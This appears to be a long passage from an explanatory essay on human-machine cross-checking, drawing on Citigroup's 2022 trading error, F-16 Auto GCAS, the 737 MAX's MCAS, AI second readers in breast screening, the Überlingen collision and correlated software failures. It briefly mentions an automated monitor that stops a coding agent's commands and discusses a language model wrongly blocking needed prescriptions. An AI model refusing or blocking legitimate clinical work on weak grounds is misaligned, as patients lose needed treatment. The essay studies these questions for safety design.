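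A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 as hard blocks. The rest were soft, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft warning concerned the size of the whole basket but gave no figure because of the missing price data. A final screen showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

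| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Soft warnings | 0 | $0 |
| Hard limits in the trader's software | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refusals on entry to the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspensions after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |

The last 42 orders, worth about $25 billion, kept trading until the trader cancelled everything, 14 minutes after sending the basket. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. The mistake cost the firm $48 million.

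The soft warnings stopped nothing, even though a correct $58 million basket would have been too small to breach the soft limits on value. In the Revlon case, a screen showing the total might have helped a checker who had worked out the right amount separately. Here, the person who saw the total on screen had made the mistake and already confirmed the wrong figure. Somebody, or some software, has to compare the total with a figure from elsewhere.

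The hard limits worked, but they were too loose. They blocked any single order above $2 billion, 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader wanted to sell. No hard limit applied to the basket as a whole, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup added one of $4 billion eleven days after the error. A limit that high should cause few false blocks on a desk that was trying to trade $58 million, so it is much easier to justify than blocking two drugs that some patients need.

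Limits can also loosen over time. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. In May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA says it would have suspended more at 5 per cent.

The people monitoring the trading did no better than the trader. A team covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them. A second team, whose software had filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake on a separate risk screen, which showed the desk's position almost $1.9 billion away from what it should have been. This comparison worked because the trader knew what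 the figure should be and the screen did not repeat the earlier false value.

### When software blocks half of an action

The hard limits removed the 58 largest orders and let the other 291 continue, although all 349 came from the same typing mistake. The strongest evidence of an error was that dozens of orders in one basket had broken the limit at once, which a rule that checks each order separately cannot detect.

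Blocking part of a correct action can create an error. The PRA describes a trade in May 2018 in which Citigroup was to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the day's closing price. The two orders would have cancelled each other out, but the stock exchange rejected both because each exceeded its size limit. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it into two smaller orders and sent the first, for two million shares, in time for the closing auction. By the time they noticed the rejected sale, the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

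Splitting a large order is an ordinary way to deal with a size limit, and the staff were not trying to evade a safety check. But people respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the task, and the new action may be riskier than the one the software refused. Something similar could happen on a ward if a system blocked one of two drugs that a patient must take together. The doctor, the nurse and the pharmacy would all need to know that the patient was missing one of the drugs.

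### Software that takes over from the pilot

An AI key can only withhold approval, which is enough when an action can wait, as when a bank holds a payment until someone looks at it. But to stop an aircraft from flying into a mountain, software has to fly the aircraft itself. That requires an *emergency override*, a power to act without the other party's approval when waiting would be dangerous.

Since 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had a system that can take control from the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is designed to prevent crashes in which a distracted, disoriented or unconscious pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts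 an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it but does not have to do anything for it to work.

Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which is probably older. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and a count of saves leaves out any times it interrupted a pilot needlessly. Still, some of the saves are hard to dispute. In one, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre, and the system began pulling the aircraft out of its dive before the student came round.

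Automatic recovery greatly reduced ground collisions in military fighters after systems that relied on the pilot to respond had failed to do so, according to LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. They also report that pilots of small civilian aircraft often ignore or switch off warning systems that go off too readily.

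Auto GCAS avoids most needless activations by waiting until the last moment at which a recovery is still possible. A pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then, so nearly all the pilots who have not reacted need help. Alarms for rare errors are unreliable because the base rate is low, and waiting raises that rate by limiting the system to a small group of cases where most alarms are real. The system can wait especially long in a fighter, which can pull up hard. Civilian autopilots generally keep their manoeuvres below twice the force of gravity, so the system would have to act earlier. In early tests, LeClair and colleagues found that software could partly make up for this by choosing among several escape routes instead of always using a straight climb.

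Their 53 test flights in a light aircraft included recreations of real accidents. The system avoided the terrain in those recreations and seldom activated needlessly, but the tests also revealed critical flaws in the software. In their proposed design, the collision system sends its commands through the ordinary autopilot, which limits how sharply the aircraft can move regardless of the command. They also want the pilot to be able to disconnect it and take over immediately.

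The US Navy also checked for needless activations when it tested automatic recovery for its older F/A-18 Hornets. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes a system that first gives visible and audible warnings. If the pilot does not respond, it levels the wings, commands a rapid pull-up and returns control at a safe altitude. Between 2023 and 2025, test pilots flew 64 flights, 16 of them mainly to check whether the system would warn or intervene when it should not. The squadrons found only minor anomalies, and the Navy planned to begin installing the system in 2026. Aviation Week reports that the Navy will also fit Auto GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

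### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software with a similarly narrow task. Its engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose, so that the MAX would handle like the older planes.

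The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. In October 2018, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, that sensor read far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

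Both MCAS and Auto GCAS moved the controls without asking the pilot, so the power to override cannot explain why Auto GCAS saved pilots while MCAS caused fatal crashes. MCAS also had a narrow task, but that did not prevent the crashes. The most serious difference was the evidence each system acted on. Comparing the 737 MAX's two sensors would have shown that at least one was wrong, just as Citigroup's software could have refused to continue when it had no price for the basket. Both programs instead proceeded with false or missing data.

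MCAS also kept acting after the captain opposed it. Each time he raised the nose, his correction only reset the software. The Navy's Hornet system, by contrast, acts when the pilot has failed to respond. Software has much better grounds for taking over from a pilot who isn't responding than from one who is actively pulling the other way, although a disoriented pilot may also confidently pull the wrong way.

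Pilots could take over from MCAS by using two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor it used. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew that crashed had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while struggling to control the plane. Before the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and the switches. The Ethiopian pilots used them, but at high speed they could not move the tail with the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

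Boeing's redesign dealt with most of these faults. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if their readings differ by much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't push harder than the pilots can pull back. Boeing could have made all these changes before the first crash, since none needed new technology.

### How easy should an override be?

People need emergency overrides too. If a patient in a drug trial like Strom's urgently needs both warfarin and the antibiotic, the clinician must be able to get past the block. Strom's design allowed this, yet four patients still waited for treatment. An override does little good if a busy clinician doesn't know about it, finds it too awkward to use, or assumes the block must be justified.

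If the override is too easy, however, the hard stop becomes a soft one. Citigroup's trader needed a single click to pass more than six hundred soft warnings. Overriding took more effort for the clinicians in Philadelphia, and they gave up more orders, including some that patients needed. It is hard to make an override difficult enough to deter only people who are wrong, because someone who is confidently wrong may work as hard to get past a block as someone who is right.

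Letting a second person release the block avoids some of this problem. In Citigroup's execution system, a separate desk could release orders that the software had suspended, and a hospital could give the same power to a pharmacist. The clinician would then have to explain the decision to someone who can disagree, instead of filling in a form designed to be tedious. But the second person must be available while the patient can still safely wait. On the morning of Citigroup's error, the desk was unstaffed because of planned leave, and its stand-ins normally did other work.

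What the machine may do should depend on how long the action can wait. A bank can usually delay a large payment for an hour with little harm, so the machine can block the payment until a person releases it. A patient with a severe infection may need a first dose of antibiotic in less than an hour, but a dispute about the second dose is less urgent. A patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait at all, so the clinician needs an emergency override.

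### Giving a language model the power to block

None of these systems used a language model. The trials at Penda Health in Kenya did, but clinicians there could dismiss every warning, so the trials could not test what happens when a model can put a prescription on hold. Anthropic's automated checker for its coding agent can stop a command, but the commands come from another AI system, not a person.

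A language model would probably meet the conditions for safe blocking less easily than a fixed limit. Citigroup's $4 billion limit gives the same result for the same basket every time, and staff can know in advance what it will block. A model that reads a whole patient record has a far broader task and may give different answers when the same question is reworded. It also depends on notes by busy people, who may have left out the reason for an unusual drug.

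If a hospital restricted the model to errors that are dangerous and easy to recognise, such as a dose ten times too high, the model would add little, because a simple dosing rule can already block most of them. The model is more useful than a rule when it has to read and weigh information, such as a kidney result buried in a letter from another hospital. However, it is also most likely to block a correct order in those cases.

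One compromise would be to let the model search widely but block an order only when it can cite a specific fact that someone can verify. If it found the kidney result, the software could hold the order, show the clinician the result and its date, and release the order once the clinician had addressed the result. If the model had only a general impression that the treatment looked wrong, the software would just issue a warning. The software could still block an order by mistake if the result was out of date or belonged to a different patient, but the clinician, unlike the Lion Air pilots, would see what the system had relied on.

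Before giving a model this power, a hospital could copy the Navy and test for needless interventions. It could run the model silently on real orders, record which ones it would have held, and ask doctors who had examined the patients to judge each case. That would measure false blocks without delaying anyone's treatment. It would not show how clinicians behave once they know the model can block their orders. Strom's ethics board was also sure, before the trial began, that it knew how they would behave.

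## What happens when the human and the AI disagree?

Breast screening offers the best evidence on disputes between people and AI systems, because both can read the same images separately and a panel of specialists can then settle the case. It is also the closest routine medicine comes to two-key checking. If a clinic replaces one of its two human readers with an AI system, a woman goes home without further tests only if the remaining reader and the AI system both find nothing wrong, or if the panel overrules the one that flagged a problem. Some centres send the panel only disputed cases, while others also send cases that both readers flagged.

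It takes years to find out whether a panel decides well. If it dismisses a cancer, nobody knows until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, which in the UK is three years later. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Some interval cancers were faintly visible on the earlier images and others grew afterwards, so even perfect readers could not have caught them all.

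### The NHS arbitration study

The most detailed study of such panels used old mammograms from two London screening centres. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, paired the first reader's original decision for each woman separately with the second reader's original decision and with the decision of Google's AI system. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under their own centre's rules. They could see whether a flag came from a colleague or the AI system.

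The researchers started with 50,000 women and analysed 45,602. Nearly all the rest had images that the AI system could not handle, for example because of breast implants. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 723 of the women analysed within 39 months of the mammogram. The original screening found 352 of these cancers, 136 were interval cancers, and the next screening found 235.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
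|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The "before" columns count a woman as flagged if either reader flagged her. With the AI system as second reader, the pair flagged about 44 of the 136 interval cancers, which the original screening had missed. That was twice as many as two humans flagged. After the panels arbitrated, 12 were still flagged, compared with 8 for two humans, so arbitration removed most of the AI system's advantage.

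In the AI arm, the panels reduced the share of healthy women flagged for recall from 11.8 to 3.2 per cent, which spared roughly 3,900 women unnecessary tests. They also dismissed about 117 cancers of all kinds, or one for every 33 healthy women spared. Among the women they recalled, one in five had cancer. The panels were therefore sorting the cases fairly well, even though they dismissed a worrying number of cancers.

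The panels overruled the AI system on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. Of these, 13 had cancers found at the original screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screening. The panels also overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, so they were right in 96 per cent of the cases where they rejected a flag. But 3.9 per cent of the women in those cases had cancer, more than twice the rate in the whole study, which means that a rejected flag still carried some information.

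### Why the panels overruled correct flags

*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the study, describes the 93 decisions as mistakes. It calls for research on building experts' trust and making the system's results easier to explain. More trust would have helped in some of these cases. In others, the panel had a good reason to object, because the AI system had correctly flagged the woman but for the wrong reason.

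Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI system had marked the wrong place. If a panel examined the marked area, saw healthy tissue and cleared the woman, it judged the AI system's evidence correctly but still missed the cancer. If the panel had recalled her, further tests might have found the cancer by luck, but it is generous to count such a flag as a success for the AI system.

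In another 24 women, the system had marked only the cancer, and these dismissals are the hardest to defend. In 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have distracted the panel or made the system seem unreliable. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the system had marked only one correctly.

The panels also had earlier mammograms, which the AI system did not use. Three quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The specialists said that the earlier images had changed their decision in about two thirds of the 93 cases. The comparison normally helps, because a shadow that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless. But a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged, so the earlier images can lead the panel towards the wrong decision.

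Panels dismiss early signs of cancer even when no AI system is involved. In the NHS study, two human readers together flagged about 51 of the cancers that the original screening had missed, and the panels kept 21. With the AI system, the pair flagged about 124 and the panels kept 31. The panels kept a smaller share of the second group, though this may be partly because the extra cancers that the AI system picked up were fainter. In a Swiss programme, radiologists had already discussed 26 per cent of the women with interval cancers at a consensus conference after their previous screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

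### The balance of accuracy and work

After arbitration, the human and the AI system together caught 49.2 per cent of the 723 cancers, and two humans caught 48.0 per cent. Both figures are low because the original screening had missed half the cancers. The AI arm recalled slightly fewer women. It was statistically *noninferior*, meaning that the researchers could rule out its being worse by more than five percentage points, a margin they had set in advance. That margin was loose, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in cancers caught was much narrower, from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better.

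Replacing the second reader halved the number of first and second reads, from 91,204 to 45,602, but raised the number of arbitrations by 53 per cent, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142 per cent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22 per cent at the centre that already sent every flagged case to a panel. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read, as Warren and colleagues assumed, the two centres would still save 36 and 44 per cent of their reading time. The saving is large, but it shifts specialists from routine reading to arbitration, and 93 per cent of the women whose cases they arbitrated were healthy.

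The study could not test how first readers behave when they know an AI system will read after them, because its first readers had made their decisions years earlier, expecting a human colleague to be the second reader. The panels knew no woman's care depended on their answers, and only one of the 22 specialists had used AI before. Google staff were among the researchers, although public money paid for the study.

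*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes plans for a much larger trial, called EDITH, of 700,000 women at 30 sites. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial will not relieve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

### Too little trust, or too much?

Swedish panels were also less likely to recall a woman flagged only by the AI system than one flagged only by a single radiologist. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, studied 54,991 women whose mammograms two radiologists and an AI system had each read separately. The panels recalled 14.2 per cent of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6 per cent of those flagged by the AI system alone. Yet 22 per cent of the women recalled on the AI system's flag alone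 had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those recalled on a single radiologist's flag.

The panels therefore demanded much stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. If they had required less, the additional women they recalled would have had less suspicious findings, and fewer than 22 per cent of them would have had cancer. But that rate could fall a long way before it reached 3.4 per cent. These rates don't show how many cancers the panels dismissed. *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the researchers planned to look for interval cancers once enough time had passed.

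An experiment in Strasbourg separated people's response to an AI system from the system's accuracy. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists could see the first reader's marks and had the final say. For each case, the researchers chose at random whether the marks came from an AI system or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told the source. All marks appeared as identical boxes.

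Second readers corrected an error in 19.1 per cent of cases when they knew who had made the first read, compared with 13.6 per cent when they did not. They also corrected the AI system's errors more readily than human ones. After accounting for whether the first read was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI system was the first reader.

Even with this extra scrutiny, final decisions were right less often after an AI read (80.8 per cent) than after a human one (85.0 per cent), because the AI system had raised many more false alarms than the radiologists and the second readers removed only some of them. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI system had marked correctly, but none that a human had marked.

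Prejudice against machines does not seem to explain those 13 dismissals, because almost as many happened when the second reader did not know that the marks came from the AI system (six) as when the reader did (seven). Most of the cancers were small or subtle. The second readers' corrections also suggest that they relied on knowledge more than general suspicion. They rejected 63 per cent of the AI system's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, which are a familiar sight, but only 21 per cent of those over harmless masses. The radiologists had read a summary of the system's common failures, and knowing which marks were the system's may have helped them apply it.

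These results seem to contradict the experiments in which doctors accepted flawed advice from ChatGPT. They also seem to contradict *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), in which ten NHS mammogram readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, examined the same cases with it. On cancers that the AI system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 per cent. But the share of healthy women they correctly cleared after the system had wrongly flagged them rose from 21 to 39 per cent.

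So the same readers seem to have relied on the AI system when it marked nothing and resisted it when it marked something harmless. When the system flags a spot, an expert can inspect it and see that it is only a calcium deposit. When the system marks nothing, the expert has no particular spot to check and little reason to keep searching. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that images on which the AI system finds nothing may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer. The students who followed a factory robot in an earlier experiment likewise overlooked defects that the robot had left unmarked.

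The NHS result could also mean that the readers simply recalled fewer women the second time, which would lead them to catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. Since everyone read without AI first, the study cannot rule this out. The AI system's scores may also have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall when they worked alone. Only two wanted to recall her after the system marked three areas but gave them scores of 35 per cent or less. The system was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in a real clinic.

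Still, whether the AI raised a flag explains much of the conflicting evidence. This is another reason for independent checks, since the absence of a flag cannot falsely reassure a reader who has already decided. The NHS and ScreenTrustCAD workflows both protected against this, so the main remaining danger was that a panel would dismiss a correct flag. The doctors who used ChatGPT lacked this protection because they could see its answer before reaching their own.

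### Objections that arrive after the human decision

Two large projects in real clinics held back the AI system's warnings of possible cancer until people had judged the images normal. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,889 women in Aberdeen in the GEMINI project. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and a third settled any dispute. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI system had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram again, this time with the system's marks.

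This happened to 1,345 women. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, so the AI system's disagreement led specialists to reverse four decisions that their colleagues had discussed.

Of the extra reviews, 63 per cent took no more than 30 seconds. In just over half of the dismissed cases, the readers said that nothing had changed since an earlier mammogram. The reviews increased the number of reads by 6 per cent and led to extra tests for 44 healthy women, or four for each cancer found, about the same as in the centre's routine screening. The 1,290 women whose cases were dismissed are due to be followed for interval cancers, but de Vries and colleagues did not yet have those results, so nobody knows how many of the quick dismissals were wrong.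 Some of the researchers worked for the companies behind the AI system.

In Germany, the PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe software with a "safety net" for the images it rates as most suspicious. If a radiologist first judges those images normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. The software also tags images it rates as clearly normal, and radiologists can see those tags before they start, so their first reading is not fully independent.

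Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 had images suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. The software showed the alert in 2,233 cases, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077 (48 per cent). This led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of cancer. About one in five accepted alerts was therefore correct. Of all the alerts shown, at least one in eleven was correct, and the share may be higher because the study does not report what happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where the radiologist rejected the alert.

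A second radiologist also read every woman's images and might have caught some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far when they write that screening would otherwise have missed them.

The next table compares these results with those of ScreenTrustCAD and another German study. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI system to two human readers for 15,356 women and sent everything it rated high risk to the panel. The percentages are shares of the AI flags that people reviewed.

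| Study | AI flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (1.0%) |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 (0.8%) |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 (1.2%) |
| PRAIM | 2,233 | 541 (24.2%) | 204 (9.1%) |

PRAIM's alerts were much more likely to reveal a cancer, partly because the software raised them for only 1.5 per cent of women, whereas the AI system in GEMINI disagreed with the human decision for 12.4 per cent. Another reason is that PRAIM's software was disagreeing with only one radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD and the study by Lehnen and colleagues, neither human reader had flagged the women, and in GEMINI at least two people had read their images and routine screening had cleared them, sometimes after arbitration. An alert that finds a cancer one time in eleven deserves more attention than one that does so one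 time in 120, but with a higher threshold the AI system doesn't flag fainter cancers.

Overall, after statistical adjustment, radiologists in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. The researchers had to adjust the results because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used the AI viewer to read images the software had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Several of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the AI software. More than half of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, so some may have been harmless, as with human double reading. Interval cancers matter because we can't tell whether patients benefit just by counting the cancers found.

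### Why the MASAI trial is not a two-key test

The best evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so chance could explain the difference. AI-supported screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

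This is strong evidence for the system as a whole, but the system did not require a human and an AI to approve each other's decisions. Lehnen and colleagues explain that the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also showed the radiologists its findings to help them search.

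The AI system thus decided how many radiologists would read each woman's images. It did not hold a key, because radiologists could clear a woman with a high score without its agreement and without a panel to resolve the dispute. A low score removed the second radiologist's check. The trial cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that using a single reader for every woman would have saved, so for most women one radiologist who could see the AI system's results made the decision. MASAI shows that software can direct specialists' attention well, but it provides little evidence on how to settle a disagreement.

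### When there is no time for a panel

Unlike a mammogram, which a panel can take a few days to discuss, a potential mid-air collision requires an immediate decision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board, many of them schoolchildren, and a DHL cargo jet with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

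Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic system that works by fixed rules. It detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. Seconds after the controller's order, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who repeated his order. The DHL crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people.

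Either plan would probably have worked if everyone had followed it. The Tupolev could have descended while the cargo jet stayed level, or climbed while the cargo jet descended. The controller did not know there were two plans, because TCAS did not send its instructions to his screen and he missed the DHL crew's radio message about their descent. A panel cannot settle a disagreement like this, even if there is time to call one, because one side does not know about it.

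The two crews had also learned different priorities. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, while Western airlines generally trained their pilots to obey TCAS. International guidance was unclear about which to follow. The same conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, when one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

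In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

This is a *precedence rule*, which settles in advance whose instruction prevails. A clinician's emergency override is also a precedence rule, but it favours the person. Aviation rules give TCAS precedence over the controller because it coordinates with the other aircraft, which a controller cannot do by voice in the last half-minute, and because its information is fresher than the controller's radar data. The controller remains in charge for the rest of the flight. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves,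 so they can refuse an instruction that would take them into the ground. On the 737 MAX, MCAS moved the tail without first giving the pilots a chance to refuse.

A precedence rule works only if everyone follows the same one, and a frightened crew may still obey the air traffic controller. At Überlingen, TCAS kept instructing the cargo jet to descend although the Tupolev was also descending. Engineers later changed the software so that it can better detect when one crew is not following its instruction and reverse the other crew's instruction.

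## How often do the human and the AI miss the same error?

The best data come from breast screening, where a specialist and an AI system miss the same cancers far more often than they would if their misses were independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for 2,001 cancers which imply that both missed about 41 per cent of them, compared with the 26 per cent expected from independent misses. Some of the cancers were not yet visible, so not every joint miss was an error.

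### Four sources of shared blind spots

Some cases are hard for any checker. Dense breast tissue, for example, can hide a tumour from both a radiologist and an AI system. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, three radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 women whose cancers had appeared between screenings, and still saw no signs of cancer in 82. An AI system scored every image from 0 to 100. Its average score was 23 for those 82 and 54 for the 37 in which the radiologists now saw something. Only 11 of the 82 scored 50 or more.

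The human and the AI may also miss the same error because they rely on the same information. Suppose a patient tells a clinician that penicillin once made her throat swell, but someone interrupts and the clinician never writes it down. An hour later the clinician has forgotten and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. An AI system that reads only the clinician's notes finds no record of an allergy and approves the order. Even if the system knows far more about drug allergies than the clinician does, it can't catch the error from those notes, and neither could a better model.

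An AI system can also learn human mistakes in training. Suppose radiologists often overlook a faint kind of wrist fracture and label those X-rays as normal. If a company trains an AI system on their labels, the system will learn to label such X-rays as normal too. The company could avoid this by training the system on labels taken from later scans that show which patients had a fracture.

Language models learn mostly from human writing, and some of their errors resemble people's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to everyday reasoning questions. In 15 of 22 combinations of question category and format, one small model's answers matched individual people's as closely as people's matched one another's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that models and people made similar kinds of error, although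 order effects were weaker in the models. This resemblance doesn't prove that the models learned the errors from human text, because a question may mislead both people and models for other reasons.

Finally, a checker who sees the proposer's reasoning first may check only what that reasoning covers. In the antibiotic example, the AI system's explanation covered only the patient's weight, so the clinician confirmed the weight and never opened the blood test. This is a separate problem from deference, because the clinician did check.

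*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people judged the tone of texts or answered logic questions. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI system's answer with an explanation. On every question the system got wrong, the people who saw its answer did worse than those who worked alone.

Talking with the AI system may protect people better. Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself. Perhaps the conversation let them test the model's reasoning. But the tasks and AI systems also differed between the two experiments, so the better result may not be due to conversation.

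### Programs that failed together

The software experiment mentioned earlier is the classic test of whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections, test fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

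Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program. Each case produced 241 results, and a program failed the case if it got any of them wrong. Even by this strict standard, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases.

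From each program's failure rate, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more would fail on the same case if their failures were independent:

**chance of a joint failure = 1 − chance that no program fails − chance that exactly one fails**

If the 27 programs failed independently, the chance that none failed on a given case would be the product of their success rates. More than one program should then have failed on about 126 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

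Chance could not plausibly explain the gap. If the failures had been independent, the number of joint failures per million cases would have had a standard deviation of about 11. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

The calculation assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every case, so students who never copied from each other could still produce this result if some cases were harder for everybody, which is the effect the covariance formula describes. The faults suggest that this is what happened. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which will be either 180 degrees or zero if they do. More than one student remembered only one of these possibilities. This made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, and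 all 37 were among the 231.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults occurred across both universities. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave "surprisingly similar" answers.

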